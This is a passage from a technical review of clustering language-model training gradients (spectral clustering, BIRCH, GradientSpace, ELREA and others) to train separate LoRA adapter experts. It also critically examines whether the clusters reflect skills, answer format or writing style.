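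Spectral clustering can find long or curved groups that k-means would split, but this isn't always an advantage. For example, gradients at 0°, 30°, 60°, 90° and 120° form a chain in which neighbours have a cosine of 0.87 but the two ends have a cosine of −0.5. A group like this may be useful for tracing a gradual change in behaviour, but if it were used to train one adapter, some of its examples would interfere with each other.

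The size of the table also limits the method. A table for 10,000 examples has 100 million entries, which took Michaud and colleagues a few hours to compute on one A100 GPU. Xia and colleagues' pool of 270,000 examples would need 73 billion entries, or about 290 GB.

Michaud and colleagues also tested the method on data with known groups. They trained a small network on 500 artificial subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law with an exponent of −1.4. Gradients from the same subtask were more similar on average, but cluster sizes fell with an exponent of only about −1.1. The clusters were therefore more even in size than the real groups, which suggests that the algorithm split common subtasks, merged rare ones, or both.

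### BIRCH and repeated splitting

BIRCH, an algorithm from 1996 for very large databases, summarises the data before grouping it. It reads the vectors one at a time and keeps a tree of small subclusters. For each subcluster it stores only the number of members, their sum and the sum of their squared lengths, which are enough to calculate the centroid and the radius:

radius² = average squared length of the members − squared length of the centroid

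A new vector moves down the tree to the nearest subcluster and joins it if the subcluster's radius would stay below a limit. Otherwise it starts a new subcluster. A second clustering step then merges the subclusters into K groups.

With gradients of length 1, the radius limit sets a minimum coherence. The squared length of a centroid equals the average cosine over all pairs of members, including each member paired with itself. Under a radius limit of 0.5, two gradients can therefore form a subcluster only if their cosine is at least 0.5. Because most gradients are nearly perpendicular, a strict limit would leave almost every example in a subcluster of its own.

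Li and colleagues chose BIRCH for ELREA because it handles large, high-dimensional datasets and outliers. They fit it to 5,000 randomly chosen examples, with a target of five clusters, and then used the fitted model to assign the remaining examples to clusters. If a cluster was more than five times as large as the smallest, they ran BIRCH again on it with a lower target. They repeated this up to three times, which typically gave 8 clusters after two rounds or 10 after three.

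This rule keeps the experts' training sets from being too uneven, but it makes the result depend on the smallest cluster. If 20 outliers formed a cluster, every cluster with more than 100 examples would qualify for splitting, however coherent it was. The limit of three rounds restricts how often this can happen but doesn't prevent it.

### Average-linkage clustering of category gradients

When the data already has category labels, the question is which categories should share an adapter. In *G3-LoRA*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with a text-to-video model and 17 categories of training videos, including camera motion, human anatomy and thermotics (melting and other effects of heat). They averaged the gradients of 100 videos in each category and clustered the 17 averages.

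They first removed the direction that the categories had in common. If g is the gradient of a mixed batch, the residual for category i is:

rᵢ = gᵢ − ((gᵢ · g) / (g · g)) × g

All 136 pairs of categories had positive cosines before this step, and 75 had negative cosines afterwards. The residuals of material and thermotics had a cosine of 0.841, while those of human clothes consistency and thermotics had a cosine of −0.818.

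The original gradients were all aligned, so the negative cosines don't mean that a small step on one category would raise the loss on the other. Subtracting a shared direction creates negative cosines by itself. If 17 residuals of equal length add up to zero, their average cosine must be −1/16. The residuals show which categories have similar gradients beyond the direction they all share. Song and colleagues checked this by taking a small step along each category's gradient and measuring the change in the other categories' losses on unseen videos. The residual cosines only weakly predicted the ranking of these changes (rank correlation 0.256).

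Average-linkage clustering starts with every item in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. The distance between two groups is the average of 1 − cosine over all pairs with one member from each group. For the gradients A, B, C and D from the earlier example, it merges C with D and A with B, both at a distance of about 0.01. The average distance between {A, B} and {C, D} is 1.13, so any cutoff distance between about 0.01 and 1.13 gives two groups.

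The sequence of merges forms a tree, and cutting the tree at different heights gives every possible K from a single run. With 17 items, the calculation is trivial, and a person can inspect the whole tree. With hundreds of thousands of examples, the calculation would need the same huge table as spectral clustering.

Song and colleagues compared four groups with five:

| Groups | Average cosine within groups | Within-group minus between-group average | Negative pairs within groups |
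|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.345 | 0.559 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.473 | 0.633 | 0 |

They chose five groups. The absence of negative pairs supports this choice better than the higher average cosine does, because smaller groups tend to be more coherent regardless of the data.

Removing the shared direction changed the groups and seems to have helped. With one adapter trained per group and the adapters then merged, the model averaged 48.18 across the 17 categories, compared with 47.35 for groups from the original gradients and 47.07 for the starting model. The 95% interval for the gain over the starting model runs from −0.08 to 2.26, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

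### The silhouette score

The silhouette score measures how much closer an example is to its own group than to the nearest other group. For one example:

silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

Here a is the example's average distance to the other members of its group, and b is its lowest average distance to the members of any other group. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the example is closer on average to another group than to its own. The average score over all examples measures the quality of the whole clustering. A researcher can compute this average for several values of K and choose the K with the highest average.

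The silhouette of gradient B in the groups {A, B} and {C, D} can be calculated with 1 − cosine as the distance. A is the only other gradient in B's group, so B's mean distance to its own group is a = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. B's cosines with C and D are 0 and −0.12, so its mean distance to the other group is b = (1 + 1.12) / 2 = 1.06. The silhouette is (1.06 − 0.01) / 1.06 = 0.99, close to the maximum of 1.

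Real gradients give much lower silhouette scores. If an example has an average cosine of 0.04 with its own group and 0.01 with the nearest other group, the cosine distances are a = 0.96 and b = 0.99, and the silhouette is only 0.03. A score near zero in the full gradient space therefore doesn't show that the groups are meaningless. Projecting the gradients onto a few shared directions raises the score because it removes much of what is specific to individual examples, so scores from spaces with different numbers of dimensions are hard to compare.

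### GradientSpace's online procedure

The algorithms above need all the gradients, or a table of their similarities, before they can finish. Sridharan and colleagues designed GradientSpace to cluster full LoRA gradients without storing them all. The procedure first warms up the adapter, then follows these steps.

1. **Build a sample.** Compute the gradients of a small validation set.
2. **Reduce it.** Use SVD to project these gradients onto their main directions of variation, trying several explained-variance thresholds.
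3. **Choose K.** Run k-means in the reduced space with different values of K and keep the K with the highest silhouette score. The centroids from that run become the starting centroids for the full dataset.
4. **Assign a batch.** Compute the full LoRA gradients for a batch of training examples and assign each one to the centroid with which it has the highest cosine.
5. **Update the caches.** Add each gradient to the cache of its cluster, which holds the most recent gradients assigned there. When a cache is full, the oldest gradient drops out.
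6. **Move the centroids.** Replace each centroid by a weighted average of its old value and the mean of its cache:

   new centroid = β × old centroid + (1 − β) × mean of the cached gradients

7. **Repeat.** Go through the data several times, repeating steps 4 to 6, until the centroids settle.
8. **Fix the groups.** Make one last pass with the centroids frozen and assign every example to the centroid with the highest cosine.

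The constant β, between 0 and 1, controls how slowly the centroids move. If β is 0.9, a centroid is at (1, 0) and the cache mean is (0.6, 0.8), the new centroid is (0.96, 0.08). The cache prevents a single unusual batch from moving a centroid too far. The final pass is necessary because examples from early batches joined groups whose centroids have since moved.

Each cache holds α times as many gradients as a batch, and Sridharan and colleagues found that α values from 5 to 10 worked well. With batches of 16, α = 5 and five clusters, the caches would hold 400 gradients in total. Their mixed dataset has 12,000 examples, so storing all its gradients would take 30 times as much memory. Using caches requires more computation, however, because every pass has to compute the gradients again.

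As written, the update formula averages the cached gradients at their original lengths, although the assignment step uses cosines. If a cache held (10, 0) and (0, 1), its mean would be (5, 0.5), less than 6° from the longer gradient. Short answers tend to have longer gradients, so they could influence the centroids' directions too much. Scaling the gradients to length 1 before caching them would prevent this.

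### How much K and the algorithm matter

On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, Sridharan and colleagues found that accuracy and cluster quality both improved up to about K = 5, then levelled off or declined slightly. The K with the best silhouette score also gave the best accuracy, which supports using the score to choose K, though only on one dataset. A larger K also leaves each expert with fewer training examples (half as many on average at K = 10 as at K = 5), so a decline in accuracy at high K could come from worse groups, too little data, or both.

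The best K also depends on the data and the purpose:

| Study | What it clusters | Algorithm | K | How it sets K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Instruction gradients | BIRCH | 8 to 10 | Target of 5, then splits large clusters |
| Sridharan and colleagues | LoRA gradients | K-means, then online updates | About 5 on MATH, 7 on mixed data | Silhouette score |
| Song and colleagues | Averages for 17 categories | Average linkage | 5 | No negative pairs within groups |
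| Michaud and colleagues | Gradients of single tokens | Spectral clustering | 400 | Tried many values |

Michaud and colleagues say it is unclear in advance how many clusters (K) to use, and they plotted cluster sizes for many values of K instead of relying on one. A developer who plans to train an adapter on each group has to keep K small, because each group needs its own training run and enough data. A researcher who only wants to examine the groups can use hundreds.

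Changing the clustering algorithm had a small effect in Li and colleagues' experiments. ELREA scored 27.33% on the maths problems with BIRCH and 27.00% with k-means, a difference of about 11 of the 3,278 test questions. Only the k-means version used PCA in that comparison. When both used it, k-means was ahead by about 24 questions. These results suggest that each algorithm needs its own data preparation, and they are not evidence that BIRCH is better.

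Clustering can recover groups almost perfectly if they are distinct enough. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) mixed solutions to maths problems from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, and clustered their randomly projected gradients. The clusters matched the model that wrote each solution with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 98.7%. This test is fairly easy because the two models may differ in style throughout their answers. Groups that differ only in the reasoning they require would be harder to recover.

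### Signs of a failed clustering

All of these algorithms return groups, even when the data has none. The easiest check is the size of each group. Li and colleagues used PCA with k-means because, without PCA, outliers produced several clusters of only a few examples each. A tiny cluster can also reflect a rare behaviour, and coherence helps distinguish that from a set of outliers. The cluster is worth a closer look if its members' gradients have clearly positive cosines with one another, but if they are nearly perpendicular, the algorithm has probably just grouped examples that fit nowhere else.

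Leftover groups can form even when k-means finds the best solution. Suppose a dataset has 100 gradients of length 1, of which 90 point the same way and ten are perpendicular to those 90 and to each other. With K = 2, the best solution puts the ten unrelated gradients in one group. The variance in that group is 0.9, compared with 0.19 for the whole dataset.

This example contradicts Sridharan and colleagues' guarantee that no group in GradientSpace has a higher variance than the full dataset. Their proof assumes an algorithm that either minimises the largest variance in any group or accepts a split only if it doesn't raise the variance. The k-means and moving-average steps do neither. They also prove that the average variance within groups, weighted by group size, can't exceed that of the full dataset, but this holds for any partition, including a random one.

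The opposite failure is one giant cluster that contains most of the data. A shared direction is a likely cause, since it gives all the gradients positive cosines with one another and hides their differences. Sridharan and colleagues describe their aim as maximising the sum of cosines within groups while minimising it between groups. If every cosine is positive, putting every example in one group achieves both. Removing the shared direction, as Song and colleagues do, addresses this cause, which splitting the giant cluster again would leave in place.

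Clusters can also reflect the length of the gradients instead of their direction if the gradients aren't scaled to the same length. For example, (1, 0) and (10, 0) point the same way but are 9 apart, while (1, 0) and the perpendicular gradient (0, 1) are only about 1.4 apart, so k-means would put the two short gradients together. A sharp difference between clusters in average gradient length or average answer length is a sign of this problem. Scaling stops k-means from grouping by gradient length, but answer length can still differ between clusters if short and long answers also have different gradient directions.

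Finally, the groups may change with the random seed or the checkpoint. The adjusted Rand index measures how well two clusterings agree. It counts the pairs of examples that both clusterings put together or both keep apart, then corrects for chance, so identical clusterings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. Li and colleagues report that different seeds gave identical or similar clusters, but they support this with plots rather than an index.

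Song and colleagues tested stability more thoroughly by comparing the tables of residual cosines at five points in training, from start to finish. The average correlation between tables was 0.966, and 65 of the 136 pairs of categories had negative residual cosines at all five points. The choice of examples mattered more than the checkpoint. Tables from three new samples of 100 videos per category correlated at 0.728 with one another. Gradients of single examples are noisier than averages over 100, so clusters of individual examples could be less stable than these tables.

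### Examples that need several abilities

All four algorithms put each example in exactly one group, which poorly describes an example that draws on several abilities. Suppose algebra and geometry problems have perpendicular gradients, and a problem that needs both has a gradient halfway between them. Its gradient has a cosine of 0.71 with each centroid, so a small compression error can determine which group it joins. If it is assigned to the algebra group, the geometry expert never trains on it.

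With more abilities, the groups may no longer correspond to abilities. If there are ten abilities and every example needs two of them, there are 45 possible pairs. A clustering with K = 45 could find the pairs, but each ability would be spread over nine groups. With K = 10, the algorithm would have to merge pairs, and the pairs it merges might not share an ability.

Michaud and colleagues call the assumption of one skill per token "likely unrealistic". They found that the loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes instead of dropping suddenly at one, which they interpret as a sign that predicting those tokens takes several skills. To reduce the problem, they clustered only tokens that the model already predicted with a loss below 0.1, which they thought were more likely to depend on a single skill. The gradient of a whole answer averages over many tokens, so it probably mixes even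 more skills.

ELREA combines the predictions of all its experts when it answers a question, but still assigns each training example to only one expert. Rosser instead uses sparse dictionary learning, which represents each gradient as a weighted sum of a few directions, so one example can belong to several groups.

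## Checking what the examples in a group have in common

The simplest way to find out what a group's examples share is to read some of them. Rosser read 20 examples from each of the 50 most coherent groups from a general instruction dataset. The top five contained short factual answers (average cosine 0.73), grammar corrections (0.67), yes-or-no answers (0.65), simple arithmetic (0.64) and sorting items into categories (0.61). Rosser concluded that gradients group data by type of task, not by topic.

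It is hard to tell from reading a group's examples why their gradients are similar, because the examples usually have several properties in common. Yes-or-no questions, for example, have the same answer format and nearly the same answer length, and they often come from the same source. Someone who reads 20 of them can't tell which of these properties made their gradients similar. Researchers get stronger evidence by varying one property while keeping the others fixed, or by comparing the groups with existing labels.

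### The same questions in seven answer formats

Kim and colleagues varied the task and the answer format independently. They took questions from five benchmarks, which test general knowledge (TriviaQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD), primary-school maths (GSM8K), science (ARC-Challenge) and predicting what a program will output (CRUXEval). They then wrote each benchmark's questions in seven formats, which fall into three classes:

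| Format class | Formats |
|---|---|
| Binary judgment | True/False, Yes/No |
| Choice of four options | A–D, a–d, W–Z, 1–4 |
| Structured text | JSON, such as {"answer": "Paris"} |

For example, a maths problem whose answer is 109 might be written as a question about whether 109 is correct, a multiple-choice question with 109 and three near misses, or a request for the number in JSON. The five benchmarks and seven formats give 35 datasets. Kim and colleagues computed gradients for 64 examples from each, using only the answer tokens. To compare two datasets, they averaged the cosine similarity between gradients over all 4,096 pairs with one example from each.

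### Correcting for noisy gradients

These averages are hard to compare directly, because gradients are noisier in some datasets than in others. The correction that Kim and colleagues use goes back to a 1904 paper by the psychologist Charles Spearman on imperfect measurements. It treats each gradient of length 1 in dataset A as a shared direction plus noise:

gradient = √c_A × μ_A + √(1 − c_A) × noise

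Here μ_A is the direction that the dataset's examples share, and c_A is the dataset's coherence. The noise is whatever is specific to one example. It averages zero and is independent from one example to the next. In the dot product of two gradients from A, the noise cancels on average and leaves √c_A × √c_A = c_A. The same calculation with one gradient from A and one from B gives:

average cosine between A and B = √(c_A × c_B) × cos(μ_A, μ_B)

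Noise therefore shrinks the average by a known factor, and dividing by that factor recovers the alignment of the shared directions:

corrected alignment = average cosine between A and B / √(c_A × c_B)

Suppose two datasets have coherences of 0.25 and 0.16 and an average cosine of 0.08. Dividing the cosine by √(0.25 × 0.16) = 0.2 gives a corrected alignment of 0.4. Two noisier datasets, each with a coherence of 0.04, would reach the same corrected alignment with an average cosine of 0.016. Without the correction, the second pair would look one-fifth as aligned as the first.

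The division also magnifies errors. If both coherences were 0.01, an error of 0.002 in the average cosine would become an error of 0.2. Kim and colleagues checked for such errors using the 280 pairs of datasets that share neither a task nor a format class. The corrected alignments of these pairs averaged −0.001, with a standard deviation of 0.008 and a maximum of 0.03, so large errors seem to have been rare. The researchers treat any value within 0.02 of zero as no alignment.

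### Alignment follows the answer format

The corrected alignment was about 0.4 between datasets with different tasks but the same class of format, and about 0 between datasets with the same task but different classes of format. On average, a science question with a lettered answer therefore has a gradient more like that of a maths question with a lettered answer than that of a science question with a yes-or-no answer. The exact symbols matter less than the structure, since formats such as A–D and 1–4 also aligned with each other.

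The pattern held in eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. It also held at ten points each in the pretraining of OLMo (from 1 billion to 4 trillion tokens) and Pythia, and throughout OLMo's later instruction and preference training. Format therefore dominates well before instruction tuning begins, and it still dominates in the larger models in this range.

The influence of format on the groups may weaken once a model has learned the format of its fine-tuning data. *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022) compared the normal gradient on RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, with the gradient on the same inputs with random labels, which can teach the model only the format. The cosine between the two was close to 1 at the start of fine-tuning but fell to about 0.2 after 400 steps, when almost all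 of the model's outputs were "True" or "False". Kim and colleagues tested general-purpose checkpoints, not models partway through fine-tuning on their formats. A warm-up long enough to teach the formats might therefore produce groups that depend less on format.

### From pairs of datasets to groups of examples

Kim and colleagues measured alignment between pairs of datasets but did not cluster the examples. Clustering could lead to different groups, because averages over whole datasets can hide differences between individual gradients. Suppose every example with the answer "True" has the gradient 0.6f + 0.8t and every example with the answer "False" has 0.6f − 0.8t, where f is a direction for the format and t is a perpendicular direction for the choice of answer. Two examples with the same answer have a cosine of 1, and two with opposite answers have a cosine of 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28. If half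 the answers in each of two datasets are "True", the average cosine between the datasets is 0.36, so the datasets seem to belong together. But k-means with two clusters would separate "True" from "False", so the examples in each group would share an answer as well as a format.

The task could also matter among examples that share a format. The corrected alignment between two tasks in the same format is 0.4, but it would be 1 if the format fully determined a dataset's shared direction. Part of the difference may come from the task, so clustering within a single format could still find groups of related tasks.

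The seven formats also don't include a written-out solution. An answer like "B" contains almost nothing about the subject, while a long explanation contains facts and reasoning steps that could affect the gradient. Kim and colleagues count about 68% of the pool that LESS selects from as long answers, so their result is strong evidence about short, constrained answers but much weaker evidence about most instruction data. They acknowledge that they used only five English question-answering benchmarks and one structured format, JSON, and that the division into classes was their own judgment.

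### Which formats LESS selects

To see whether format also affects data selection in practice, Kim and colleagues examined the examples that Xia and colleagues had selected with LESS and released. For each of three target benchmarks, LESS had picked 13,533 examples, or 5% of the pool. The pool contained no data from the benchmarks themselves. Kim and colleagues labelled the answer formats with a set of rules and divided each format's share of the selected examples by its share of the pool. The last column below multiplies the two figures before it:

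| Target | Its answer format | Share of pool | Over-representation | Approximate share of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Option letter | 0.9% | 3.7 times | 3% |
| BBH | Chain of thought | 3.2% | 2.4 times | 8% |
| TyDiQA | Short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 times | 48% |

Examples in formats unlike the target's were under-represented in what LESS selected. For MMLU, long answers' share of the selected examples was only 0.2 times their share of the pool. The pattern was the same for all three random seeds.

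The audit shows that LESS clearly favors examples in the target's format, but format alone doesn't determine the selection. LESS picks 5% of the pool overall, so a ratio of 3.7 means that it picked about 18% of the examples with letter answers and rejected the rest, even though they were also in the right format for MMLU. The audit is also observational, so the selected multiple-choice questions may resemble MMLU in subject as well as in format.

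The rules for labelling formats are another source of uncertainty. They matched hand-assigned labels in 27 of 30 cases, but they labelled only 6% of the answers in a dataset of chain-of-thought solutions as chains of thought. Counting all of that dataset's answers as chains of thought lowers the figure for BBH from 2.4 to 1.7. Kim and colleagues accept that data in the target's format often improves benchmark scores, but they dispute Xia and colleagues' explanation for the gains.

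### Recovering minority groups in classification data

In some other settings, gradient clusters have matched labels researchers already had. *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* (Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues, 2022) introduced GRASP, a method for finding minority groups in classification data. One of the paper's datasets, Waterbirds, contains photographs of land birds and water birds. Most of the birds appear on a matching background, and the minority groups are land birds on water and water birds on land.

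GRASP clusters the gradients of each class separately, so it looks for different backgrounds among the land birds and then among the water birds. It uses DBSCAN, an algorithm that forms clusters where points are dense and treats isolated points as outliers. Zeng and colleagues measured how well the clusters matched the true groups with the adjusted Rand index, and ran the same algorithm on the input features for comparison:

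| Dataset | Groups within each class | Gradients | Input features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Race and sex | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Whether the comment mentions an identity | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Gradients did better than input features on all three datasets, though only slightly on the one text dataset. Much of the gap on Waterbirds is there because DBSCAN failed on the input features. With k-means, the input features scored 0.39 and the gradients 0.72.

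The reason gradients help is specific to this kind of problem. For Waterbirds, Zeng and colleagues took gradients from a logistic regression, a simple classifier that outputs a probability p for one of the two classes. If x is the vector of input features and y is the correct label (0 or 1), then:

gradient = (p − y) × (x, 1)

When y = 0 and the classifier correctly predicts p = 0.02, the example's gradient is its features multiplied by 0.02, which is close to zero. If the classifier wrongly predicts p = 0.9, the gradient is 90% as long as the feature vector. A classifier that relies on the background will mostly be right about the majority and wrong about the minority, so the size of the error separates the two groups. Zeng and colleagues note that this makes it harder to find subgroups among the examples the classifier gets right.

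The explanation doesn't apply to methods that scale every gradient to length 1. Within a class, p − y always has the same sign, so scaling removes the size of the error and leaves only the direction of (x, 1). Clustering the scaled gradients is then almost the same as clustering the input features. GRASP avoids this by subtracting the class's average gradient before computing cosines. GRASP's success is therefore weak evidence that gradient clusters in language models reflect anything similar.

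GRASP clusters examples within each class, which is still useful for language models. The examples being clustered all have the same correct answer, so differences between answers can't determine the groups. Clustering within one answer format would have a similar effect.

### Reasoning strategy or writing style

Gradient clusters match known labels most closely in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, which reports an F1 score of 98.7% for separating maths solutions by DeepSeek-R1 from those by GPT-OSS-120B. The gradients came from a third model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. Training on the clusters worked almost as well as training on the true labels. The researchers say the two teacher models have distinct problem-solving styles. The result would be important evidence about skills if the clusters reflected different ways of reasoning, but differences in wording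 or length could produce the same score.

Wording alone is usually enough to identify which model wrote a text. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell apart the answers of five chatbots, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. They then altered the answers in various ways and trained it again:

| Version of the answers | Accuracy |
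|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Only formatting marks, such as headings and lists | 73.1% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Putting the words in random order destroys the reasoning, so the 88.9% accuracy must come almost entirely from vocabulary. But the high accuracy after paraphrasing and translation suggests that the models also differ in content, for example in how much detail they give. These were general chat answers, and the classifier learned from 10,000 labelled answers per model. The experiment shows that texts contain strong signs of which model wrote them, but it can't show whether gradient clusters depend on those signs.

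Length might also separate the two teachers. Shmidman, Fredman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason*, collected solutions from versions of the same two models for 242,000 maths problems that both had solved correctly. DeepSeek-R1 used about 15,500 tokens per solution and GPT-OSS-120B about 3,500, so a simple cutoff on length could probably identify the teacher in most cases. The solutions in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* were shorter, so the gap may have been smaller there, but that paper did not compare its clusters with groups based on length or wording. Its result therefore shows that gradient clusters can recover which teacher wrote a solution, but not whether the clusters reflect strategy.

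Countdown, another task in the same work, would allow a better test. The model must combine several numbers to reach a target, and the training solutions come from two search programs. One uses depth-first search, which follows one sequence of operations as far as it can before going back. The other uses breadth-first search, which tries all possible first operations before any second ones. The strategy behind each solution is known, and differences in personal style cannot affect the result. The researchers used these strategy labels for training but did not check whether gradient clusters recover them. Such a test would need solutions of similar length, since the two searches may take different numbers of steps.

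### Gradient similarity and text similarity

If gradient clusters mostly reflect wording, a text embedding should be able to predict them. Sridharan and colleagues argue against this on the basis of the weak correlation in their 500 sentence pairs, which they support with a scatter plot but no correlation coefficient. Their own results with routers, which choose the expert for each new input, seem to point the other way:

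| How the router chooses an expert | Accuracy | Time per input |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of keywords | 78.5% | 0.01 ms |
| Closest average embedding | 95.1% | 5.0 ms |
| Closest average gradient | 96.4% | 2,089.3 ms |
| Text classifier trained on the clusters | 99.4% | 3.9 ms |

What these results mean depends on the definition of accuracy, which Sridharan and colleagues do not give. Accuracy is most likely the share of inputs for which the router picks the cluster that the gradients had assigned, since the text classifier trains on those assignments. It could also be the share of inputs that go to the expert with the best answer, but Sridharan and colleagues don't describe running every expert on every input to find out. It can't be the share of questions that the system answers correctly, because that share never exceeds 59.1% in their experiments.

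If that is right, the text of a prompt is enough to predict its gradient cluster almost perfectly. But the inputs may not have been new to the classifier, and the score depends on the sizes of the clusters. If one cluster contained 70% of the data, a router that always chose it would score 70%. Still, the embedding router only compares each input with an average for each cluster, so its score of 95.1% is hard to explain unless the clusters differ clearly in their text.

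This is consistent with the result for sentence pairs. The benchmark contains single sentences, and the cosine between two individual gradients is noisy. The mixed fine-tuning dataset contains 3,000 examples each of finance questions, children's stories, programming and maths. Two maths problems may have a gradient similarity unrelated to their embedding similarity, but maths problems as a whole differ from children's stories in both gradients and embeddings. Clusters depend mainly on these larger differences, so the weak correlation between pairs is poor evidence that gradient clusters differ from groups based on text.

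The embedding router is built by averaging the embeddings within each gradient cluster, so its high accuracy doesn't show that clustering the embeddings from scratch would divide the data the same way. Clustering the same examples both ways and calculating the adjusted Rand index between the results would test this.

Sridharan and colleagues also listed the most characteristic words of their seven clusters. Four of the lists closely match the four sources, with words such as "stock" and "tax" in one, "girl" and "mom" in another, "def" and "import" in a third, and "sqrt" and "equation" in the fourth. Other lists mix vocabularies, such as "function" with "price", and the researchers take this as a sign that the clusters reflect a text's function more than its source. But source, subject and answer format mostly go together in this dataset, since programming answers contain code and stories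 are in prose, so the word lists can't show which of these the gradients reflect.

### A procedure for checking gradient clusters

Testing for these alternatives takes little compute. Kim and colleagues measured all 2,240 of their examples on a seven-billion-parameter model in about one GPU-hour. The first four steps below use a small test set in which task and format vary independently, and the rest use the real data.

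1. Choose several tasks and write the same questions in several answer formats, including a full written solution. Use equally many examples of each combination, and make each possible answer equally common within a format. Four tasks, four formats and 50 questions per task give 800 examples.

2. Compute the gradients exactly as for the real data, with the same model, checkpoint, tokens, compression and scaling. For example, if the real method uses only instruction tokens, the test must do the same.

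3. Cluster the test set and calculate the adjusted Rand index twice, once against the task labels and once against the format labels. With four clusters that match the formats exactly, the index is 1 for format and about 0 for task. Then try 16 clusters, in case both properties matter. If each combination of task and format forms its own cluster, the index is 0.33 for both.

4. Cluster the examples of each format separately and compare the results with the task labels. If the agreement is high here but was low in step 3, the gradients do reflect the task, and differences in format were hiding it. In that case, clustering the real data one format at a time may give more useful groups.

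5. Cluster the real data and compare the groups with answer length, source dataset and clusters of text embeddings. Divide the lengths into as many bands as there are clusters, so that the adjusted Rand index applies to all three comparisons. If the groups agree with both source and length, repeat the length comparison within a single source to see which one matters.

Even when the loss is averaged over tokens, it is still necessary to check whether the examples in a group have similar lengths. *Under the Influence* describes a similar problem in scoring sentences by their probability, where dividing by length replaces a bias towards short sentences with one that depends on how words split into tokens.

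6. If the groups might reflect reasoning strategies, have one model rewrite all the answers in the same style and at similar length, then compute the gradients and cluster again. Groups that disappear probably depended on style or length. Groups that remain could still reflect the original author, since the classifier of Sun and colleagues was right 91.4% of the time after paraphrasing. Solutions by a single author who uses two known strategies make a stronger test.

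7. Repeat the clustering with different random seeds, different samples of the data and a later checkpoint, and calculate the adjusted Rand index between the runs. This also helps in reading the earlier comparisons. If two seeds agree with each other at only 0.5, an agreement of 0.45 with the format labels is nearly as strong as the agreement between the runs themselves. If the seeds agree at 0.95, the same 0.45 means that the groups consistently reflect something besides format.

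## Training a separate adapter on each group

When groups of examples have conflicting gradients, a single adapter has to compromise between them. In the example with four gradients, this compromise loses more than half of the progress that separate copies of the model could make. Training a separate adapter on each group avoids this loss, but each adapter then learns from less data, and the system needs a way to choose or combine adapters for each new question.

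Several adapters together often do better than one, however the data is divided, so a gain from training them on gradient clusters doesn't prove that gradients are a good way to group examples. A random-partition control separates the two effects by repeating the training with the same number of groups, of the same sizes, but with examples assigned at random. Random groups did almost as well as gradient clusters with ELREA but far worse with GradientSpace.

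### How ELREA trains and combines its experts

Li and colleagues first train one adapter on the whole dataset for two epochs. They use the gradients from this base adapter to cluster the examples. Each expert then starts from the base adapter and trains for another two epochs on one cluster, at an initial learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 5 × 10⁻⁵. The clusters don't overlap, so training all the experts takes about as much computation as training the base adapter.

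To answer a new question, ELREA computes the gradient of the question's text and its cosine with each cluster's centroid. These cosines can be very close together, so the method standardises them by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. It then converts the standardised values z₁ to z_K into weights:

weight of expert c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The base adapter gets a weight of 1 minus the highest cosine, so its weight is larger when the question is unlike all the clusters. To choose each token, ELREA multiplies every adapter's output scores by that adapter's weight, sums the weighted scores for each candidate token across adapters and picks the candidate with the highest total.

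Suppose there are three clusters, and a question's gradient has cosines of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 with their centroids. The standardised values are 1.22, 0 and −1.22, so the experts get weights of 0.72, 0.21 and 0.06. The base adapter gets 0.80, or 44% of the total. Cosines of 0.102, 0.101 and 0.100 would give the experts the same weights, because standardising removes the size of the gaps. If one of eight clusters matched a question far better than the rest, its expert could still get at most about 75% of the experts' weight, so ELREA always blends several adapters.

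### How GradientSpace picks one expert

Sridharan and colleagues train each expert on one cluster from the online procedure, and no adapter is trained on all the data. Each expert starts from the warm-up adapter, which was trained on a random 5% of the examples. They report that this works better than starting from a new adapter.

The router is a small text classifier. A pretrained encoder, which stays frozen, turns the question into a vector h, and a single trained layer turns that vector into a probability for each cluster:

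probabilities = softmax(W h + b)

Training the router adjusts only W and b, using each training example's cluster as the correct label. GradientSpace needs gradients only during training. For a new question, the system loads the expert for the most probable cluster. That expert generates the whole answer, so if the router picks the wrong one, no other expert can correct the answer.

### What each method costs at inference

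Sridharan and colleagues estimate the computation per question from two quantities, F_base for one pass through the original model and F_LoRA for one pass through an adapter. If ELREA combines k adapters, the totals are:

ELREA: (1 + k) F_base + (3 + k) F_LoRA

GradientSpace: about F_base + F_LoRA

With eight experts and the base adapter, k is 9, and ELREA needs about ten times as much computation as GradientSpace. This estimate is probably too low for ELREA, because it counts only a single pass through the original model for the gradient. Computing gradients for the adapters in the early layers also takes a backward pass through the frozen layers above them.

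The gradient is computed once per question, but the k adapters run again for every token, so for a long answer most of ELREA's extra computation comes from the adapters rather than the router. Li and colleagues run all the adapters in parallel by copying the question once for each, which shortens the wait but takes more memory. Dropping the adapters the router weights least would reduce the computation, but accuracy rose with the number of adapters they kept.

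For short answers, the router matters more, since computing a gradient takes far longer than running a small text classifier.

### ELREA compared with random groups

Li and colleagues tested ELREA mainly on Gemma-2b, which has 2.5 billion parameters. They used the four sets of maths problems, where training and test questions are similar, and general instruction data, for which the tests were BBH and MMLU. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

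| Method | Maths, rank 8 | Maths, rank 64 | Average of BBH and MMLU, rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter on all the data | 18.61 | 26.39 | 30.47 |
| ELREA | 20.41 | 27.33 | 31.44 |
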